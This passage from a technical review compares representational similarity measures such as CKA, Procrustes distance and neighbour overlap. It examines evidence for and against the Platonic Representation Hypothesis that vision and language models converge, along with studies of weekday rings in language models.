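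No measure did best on every test. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use for this purpose, was the best overall choice for vision. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half. Scaling the activations also affected the results. For one graph network, Procrustes distance had a correlation of 0.63 with differences in predictions when the matrices were scaled to the same size, but −0.18 when they were not.

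The tests based on predictions are the weakest part of the benchmark. Ten networks give only 45 pairs, which are not independent, and networks that differ only in their seed have similar accuracies, so there is little variation to explain. The tests based on groups of networks have a clearer right answer, but Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what the networks learn. All tests except the last use only the final hidden layer.

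ReSi doesn't test for the biases described above. It ranks the measures separately for each architecture, so most comparisons are between layers of the same width. A chance level that raises all scores equally doesn't change their order. CKA's good results on ReSi therefore don't justify comparing raw CKA scores between a narrow model and a wide one.

None of the 24 measures uses the pullback metric. IMD comes closest to an intrinsic measure, but its mixed results are weak evidence against intrinsic geometry because it does not use information about which input corresponds to which point, and several of the tests depend on that information.

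MSA's main test with a known answer is still the one its developers designed, which uses rich and lazy networks. On that test, MSA would have tied with Procrustes distance, RSA and kernel CKA under ReSi's criteria, which use only the order of the scores. MSA could be added to ReSi only for the image networks, on a slice with at least two dimensions. The groups trained with different amounts of image alteration would suit MSA best, because rotation and brightness are continuous variables that a researcher can use as coordinates.

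## How much geometry independently trained networks share

Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA in 2019 and tested it on networks of the same design trained from different random initial weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. This was nearly always the layer at the same depth when they measured similarity with CKA, but rarely when they used CCA. Networks that differ only in their random seed therefore share enough geometry for CKA to match their layers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes the much broader proposal that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input converge on one representation of the world as they become more capable.

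### The argument for convergence

Huh and colleagues argue in part that training on more tasks leaves fewer representations to choose from, because fewer are good enough for many tasks than for one. They also argue that larger networks can get closer to the best available representation, and that deep networks tend to favour simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows from the mathematics. This world consists of discrete events, and events that occur close together form pairs. A contrastive learner learns to tell these pairs from random ones. For two events x and x′, the dot product of their activation vectors at the optimum is, up to a constant,

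log [P(x, x′) / (P(x)P(x′))].

The fraction is how many times more often the two events occur together than they would by chance. Suppose each event has exactly one photograph and one caption. Captions then occur together with the same probabilities as photographs, so a vision model and a language model learn the same table of dot products, and therefore the same distances.

Real data don't fit the one-to-one assumption. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that an image has many valid descriptions and a caption can fit many images.

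The conclusion also depends on the objective, even in a world built to produce convergence. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies a finite version of this world with two contrastive objectives. If the first learner places two events at squared distance D, the second places them at 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a constant of the model. With t = ½, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The order of the distances stays the same, so both learners have the same nearest neighbours. But the ratios change, and CKA stays below 1 however much data the learners receive.

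Trained networks differed more than this. When Shi and colleagues trained image networks with the two objectives on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs failed the test of agreement even on neighbours.

### Neighbours and distances after calibration

Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. They gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then measured the mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 10) for the best-matching pair of layers. The overlap rose as the language models became better at predicting text.

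The scores are low. Koepke and colleagues obtained 0.135 for DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated models. A score of 0.135 means that an image and its caption share, on average, between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 language models from three families (BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and 17 vision transformers from five families, making 204 pairs. They calibrated each pair's highest score against shuffled pairings of images and captions. The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with the language model's capability.

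| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Procrustes distance, as a similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(The Procrustes result covers only the pairs with DINOv2 models.)

From these results, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods but not on a shared global geometry. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same distances also have the same neighbours. The calibrated results concern the trend in global similarity, not its existence. All 204 pairs still had a CKA significantly above chance, and correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 are weak but not zero.

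Gröger and colleagues also conclude that the models share neighbours but not local distances. They base this on Gaussian CKA with a kernel width of 0.1, which was indistinguishable from chance for most pairs of models. This kernel is too narrow for 1,024 inputs. In the same dataset, Koepke and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.80 between an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2. For vectors of length 1, this is a squared distance of 0.40, which gives a kernel value of exp(−0.40/0.02), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The kernel matrix is then almost the identity, so CKA is close to 1 however the images and captions are paired. Even models that agreed perfectly on local distances could hardly have scored above the shuffled pairings. At a width of 0.5, the kernel value at the same distance is 0.45, and CKA rose above chance, although its trend with model size flattened.

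### The effect of choosing the best layers

Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating the highest score can itself remove the trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA depends on how many directions a layer's activations spread over, so it varies between layers. When the score is a maximum over layers, its threshold follows the largest chance level among all pairs of layers, which may not come from the best-matching pair.

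Suppose the best pair of layers has a CKA of 0.40 for a small language model and 0.45 for a large one, with a chance level of 0.05 for both. Calibrating these layers alone gives 0.37 and 0.42, so the large model scores higher. If the highest chance level anywhere in the network is 0.10 for the small model and 0.25 for the large one, calibrating the maximum instead gives 0.33 and 0.27, which reverses the order. Calibrating the maximum is still a valid test of whether a pair of models is more similar than chance, but the size of the calibrated score also depends on layers outside the best pair.

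Shi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size within four model families, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Highest CKA | Highest CKA, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in Pythia, where the raw score grew about four times as fast as the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead used fixed layers, at mid depth or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept the same sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

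This conclusion is fair, but it isn't evidence for convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each in this experiment, too few for a significant trend. The results for debiased CKA, whose chance level is zero at every layer, also conflict. Calibration barely changed its trends within the four families, but Gröger and colleagues found that calibration removed its correlation with capability across all 204 pairs.

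The trends depend on preprocessing as well. Huh and colleagues' procedure clips extreme activations before scaling each vector to length 1. Without the clipping, the trends at mid depth in BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for shared neighbours. This is probably because language models often have a few units with very large activations, which dominate all the distances unless they are clipped. So a routine preprocessing choice can reverse even the trend in shared neighbours, on which the Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses both rely.

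### Coarse and fine neighbourhoods

In a sample of only 1,024 inputs, an image's ten nearest neighbours can be unrelated to it because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues therefore searched for neighbours among up to 15 million images and captions. As the collection grew, neighbour overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they compared the ten nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 when they compared only the nearest one. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours compared was 1% of the collection.

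Their explanation is that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the members of a category differently. For a photograph of a car, the closest image may show another car in the same pose, while the closest caption may name the same model of car. If a small collection has only one other car, both searches may return it.

Shi and colleagues reply that the fall comes at least partly from a change of scale, because a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger collection. They measured overlap at k = 10 as a set of photographs grew 64-fold, from 256 to 16,384. For pairs of one vision model and one language model, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, about 9% of its initial value. The typical rate of decline for pairs of vision models implies a fall to about 42%. Copies of the language model Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds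 kept about 96% of their initial overlap.

These results are compatible with those of Koepke and colleagues. Identical representations would have the same neighbours at every scale, so even a fall in similarity caused by a change of scale shows that the fine structure differs. How much geometry two networks share therefore depends heavily on how they differ. Pythia models trained from different seeds share even fine neighbourhoods, different vision models share some of them, and a vision and a language model share mainly coarse ones.

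The studies of convergence also rely on old language models. The 12 language models in the 204 pairs all date from 2023 or earlier, but the hypothesis is about what happens as models become more capable. When Koepke and colleagues reran the original experiment with more recent models, the overlap levelled off.

### Comparing spanning trees

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that comparing CKA with neighbour overlap changes two things at once, since CKA is global and uses the sizes of distances, while neighbour overlap is local and uses only which inputs are close. To separate these differences, the paper uses the overlap between minimum spanning trees, a global measure that ignores the sizes of distances.

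A spanning tree connects n inputs with n − 1 links and no loops, and the minimum spanning tree has the smallest total length. It can be built by going through the pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and adding a link whenever no path yet connects the two inputs. If one network places inputs A, B, C and D on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, the links are A–B, B–C and C–D. If another network swaps the positions of C and D, its links are A–B, B–D and D–C. Two of the three links are the same, so the overlap is 2/3.

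The tree has to connect all the inputs, so if they form two distant clusters, it must contain a link between them. Every input's ten nearest neighbours, however, may lie in its own cluster. You and colleagues measured the overlap between trees for the same 204 pairs of models and 1,024 inputs, again using the best layers and calibrating the result. All pairs shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with model size. Across the pairs, tree overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap. The team concludes that convergence extends from local neighbourhoods to global structure.

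The correlation of 0.968 weakens this argument, because it suggests that the two measures capture nearly the same thing. Shi and colleagues explain that the tree always contains the link between an input and its nearest neighbour, because this is the input's shortest link and the input is still unconnected when the procedure reaches that link. In their measurements, on 2,047 inputs and 136 pairs of models, such links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared.

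The other links, which join separate groups of neighbours, are better evidence of global structure. More of them matched than expected by chance in every pair of models at the last layer, and in 93% of pairs at mid depth. But Shi and colleagues did not find a clear trend with model size. For BLOOMZ at the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.57, not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Vision and language models therefore share some structure between neighbourhoods, but it is uncertain whether larger models share more.

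### How closely distances agree

You and colleagues also tested distances directly. They divided all distances in a layer by their 90th percentile, so that layers of different scales are comparable. If two inputs are neighbours in both networks, at distances d₁ and d₂, they count with the weight

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

instead of 1. The constant τ sets how strict the comparison is. The same weight applies to links that two spanning trees have in common. The table shows how much of the average calibrated score remains.

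| τ | Weight of a 10% mismatch | Neighbours | Tree links | Neighbours, Riemannian | Tree links, Riemannian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 79.0% | 72.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 25.8% | 20.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

The drop to about 6% occurs at τ = 0.01, which is a very strict setting. A 10% mismatch has a weight of roughly e⁻¹⁰ there, so two distances contribute only if they agree to within a few per cent. The first row gives a better idea of the typical mismatch. If every shared neighbour had the same mismatch, a weight of 0.856 at τ = 1 would correspond to a difference in log distance of about 0.16, so one distance would be about 17% longer than the other.

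Actual mismatches vary. If the differences in log distance follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.17, the expected scores are 86%, 37% and 6%, close to the values for neighbours in the table. So a typical mismatch of 15% to 20% is enough to explain the whole decline. This inference is rough, because the scores are averages of calibrated maxima and the best layers can change with τ.

It's hard to say whether 15% to 20% is a close match. Distances between inputs often vary little in wide layers, so unrelated distances might differ by a similar amount. You et al. report that the weighted neighbour score is significantly above chance for all 204 pairs, even at τ = 0.001. But shuffling the captions destroys the shared neighbours as well as any agreement on their distances, so shared neighbours alone could produce this result. Shuffling only the distances among the shared neighbours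 would be a better test of whether the distances agree.

The trend with model size is stronger evidence because rank correlations use only the order of the scores. They would not change if the only effect of a smaller τ were to shrink all scores by the same factor. The table gives the average rank correlation between model size and calibrated score within each family.

| Size that varies | Score | No weight | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
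|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Neighbours | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Language model | Tree links | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Vision model | Neighbours | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Vision model | Tree links | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

You et al. found that the decline from τ = 1 to τ = 0.0001 was significant in all four rows. However, the last column is not very informative. A pair of models with a neighbour overlap of 0.13 has about 1,300 shared neighbours in this sample, and at τ = 0.0001 the weights of those neighbours add up to only about one. The score then depends on a few distances that happen to be almost identical.

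Moving from the unweighted score to τ = 0.1, where many neighbours still contribute, lowered the correlation between language-model size and the neighbour score from 0.91 to 0.38, but lowered the correlation for vision-model size only from 0.76 to 0.71. Larger vision models therefore seem to match language models better on moderately precise distances as well as on neighbours. For larger language models, the improvement is mostly in which inputs are neighbours.

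Vision and language models could instead rank all distances in the same order but stretch long and short distances differently, like the two learners in the idealised world. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting a curve that converts one model's squared distances into the other's. The best increasing curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the difference than a straight line did. The models therefore differ in which pairs of inputs they place farther apart, and no common conversion of distances would remove that difference.

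The Riemannian columns in the earlier table show a test of whether straight-line distance caused the disagreement between networks. For each input, You and colleagues estimated the spread of its 30 nearest neighbours along the ten main directions, then measured displacements relative to that spread. To find the length of each link in the spanning tree, they added up these relative lengths along the shortest path through a neighbour graph. The new distances would agree exactly if two networks differed only by a local linear map of these ten directions, because the map would change the displacements and the spread together. In the test, the networks agreed less than they had with straight-line distance.

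Low agreement between the networks is weak evidence that their intrinsic geometry differs, because 30 neighbours give a noisy estimate of the spread in ten directions, and noise alone would lower agreement. Comparing two estimates for the same network would show how much. The method also doesn't compute the pullback metric.

The results were similar for 143 pairs of video and language models. At τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the weighted neighbour scores were 29% and 4% of the unweighted scores, respectively.

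### Rings of weekdays in language models

The studies described so far compare whole collections of images and captions. Researchers have also looked for the manifold of a single concept, such as a ring for the days of the week or a helix for numbers. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined the weekday ring in the language models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. They averaged the activations for prompts that mention each day, then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

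In all three models, the shortest closed route through the seven points followed the calendar. Seven points have 360 closed routes, so this agreement is very unlikely to be an accident. But it may come from the models' training text. Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that correlations in training data can produce circular arrangements. Neighbouring days probably occur in similar contexts, and any model that learns these statistics could place them close together.

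The models also responded similarly to movement around the ring. Gupta and colleagues moved the activations at an early layer around the ring and measured the response of a late layer. They used the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J from the early layer to the late one, whose square is the trace of the pullback metric JᵀJ. The response was weak near each of the seven days and strong between them. This held in every direction tested in Llama and Mistral, but was clearest along the ring in GPT-2 XL. The later layers thus compress the region around each day and stretch the gaps, much as image classifiers stretch the space around class boundaries.

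This suggests seven separate states arranged in a circle rather than a continuous scale of time. Further tests on Llama support this. Mentioning an hour of the day shifted the activations by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving them the same distance along a direction outside the ring that separated early from late hours changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, the activations mostly moved inwards from one of the days rather than settling between them.

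A shared ring could therefore mislead a researcher who compared only the fitted curves. The models share the calendar order and the seven states, but the curve between the states comes from the fit. Gupta and colleagues fitted each ring separately, so their results don't show whether the spacing of the days also matches. MSA can't determine this, because its distance is always zero on a one-dimensional manifold. Researchers could determine it by comparing the Procrustes distance between the models' sets of seven averages with the distances for other orders of the days.

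### Shared neighbours, features and computation

Two networks can give an input the same nearest neighbours for different reasons. Suppose that every photograph of a boat in a collection also shows water. One network might group these photographs by hull shape and another by water colour, and their neighbour lists could still be identical. The difference would appear only on inputs that have one feature without the other, such as a boat in a car park. A larger sample of the original kind would not reveal it.

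*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection and connects it with the disjunction problem, a standard difficulty for theories of what a mental state represents. If a state occurs in response to both hulls and water, the correlation alone doesn't determine whether it represents hulls, water or either of the two. The paper argues that without a criterion for what fixes a representation's content, the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation. It suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to analyse how networks use their representations in tasks.

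Neighbour lists also omit much of what later layers use. For example, if the data form a flat sheet in one layer and a loosely wound spiral in another, a dense sample can have the same nearest neighbours in both, but a linear decoder can recover position along the sheet only from the flat one. If a feature is something a linear decoder can read out, the two layers have different features.

Researchers have to intervene on a network to get evidence about how it computes. Gupta and colleagues cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to compute. Gupta and colleagues saw something similar in their own experiment with hours, where moving along the ring hardly affected the predicted time. To test whether two networks share a computation, researchers could make corresponding changes to both sets of activations and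 compare the effects on the outputs. Similar effects would be much stronger evidence than shared neighbours, especially on inputs where different features predict different answers.
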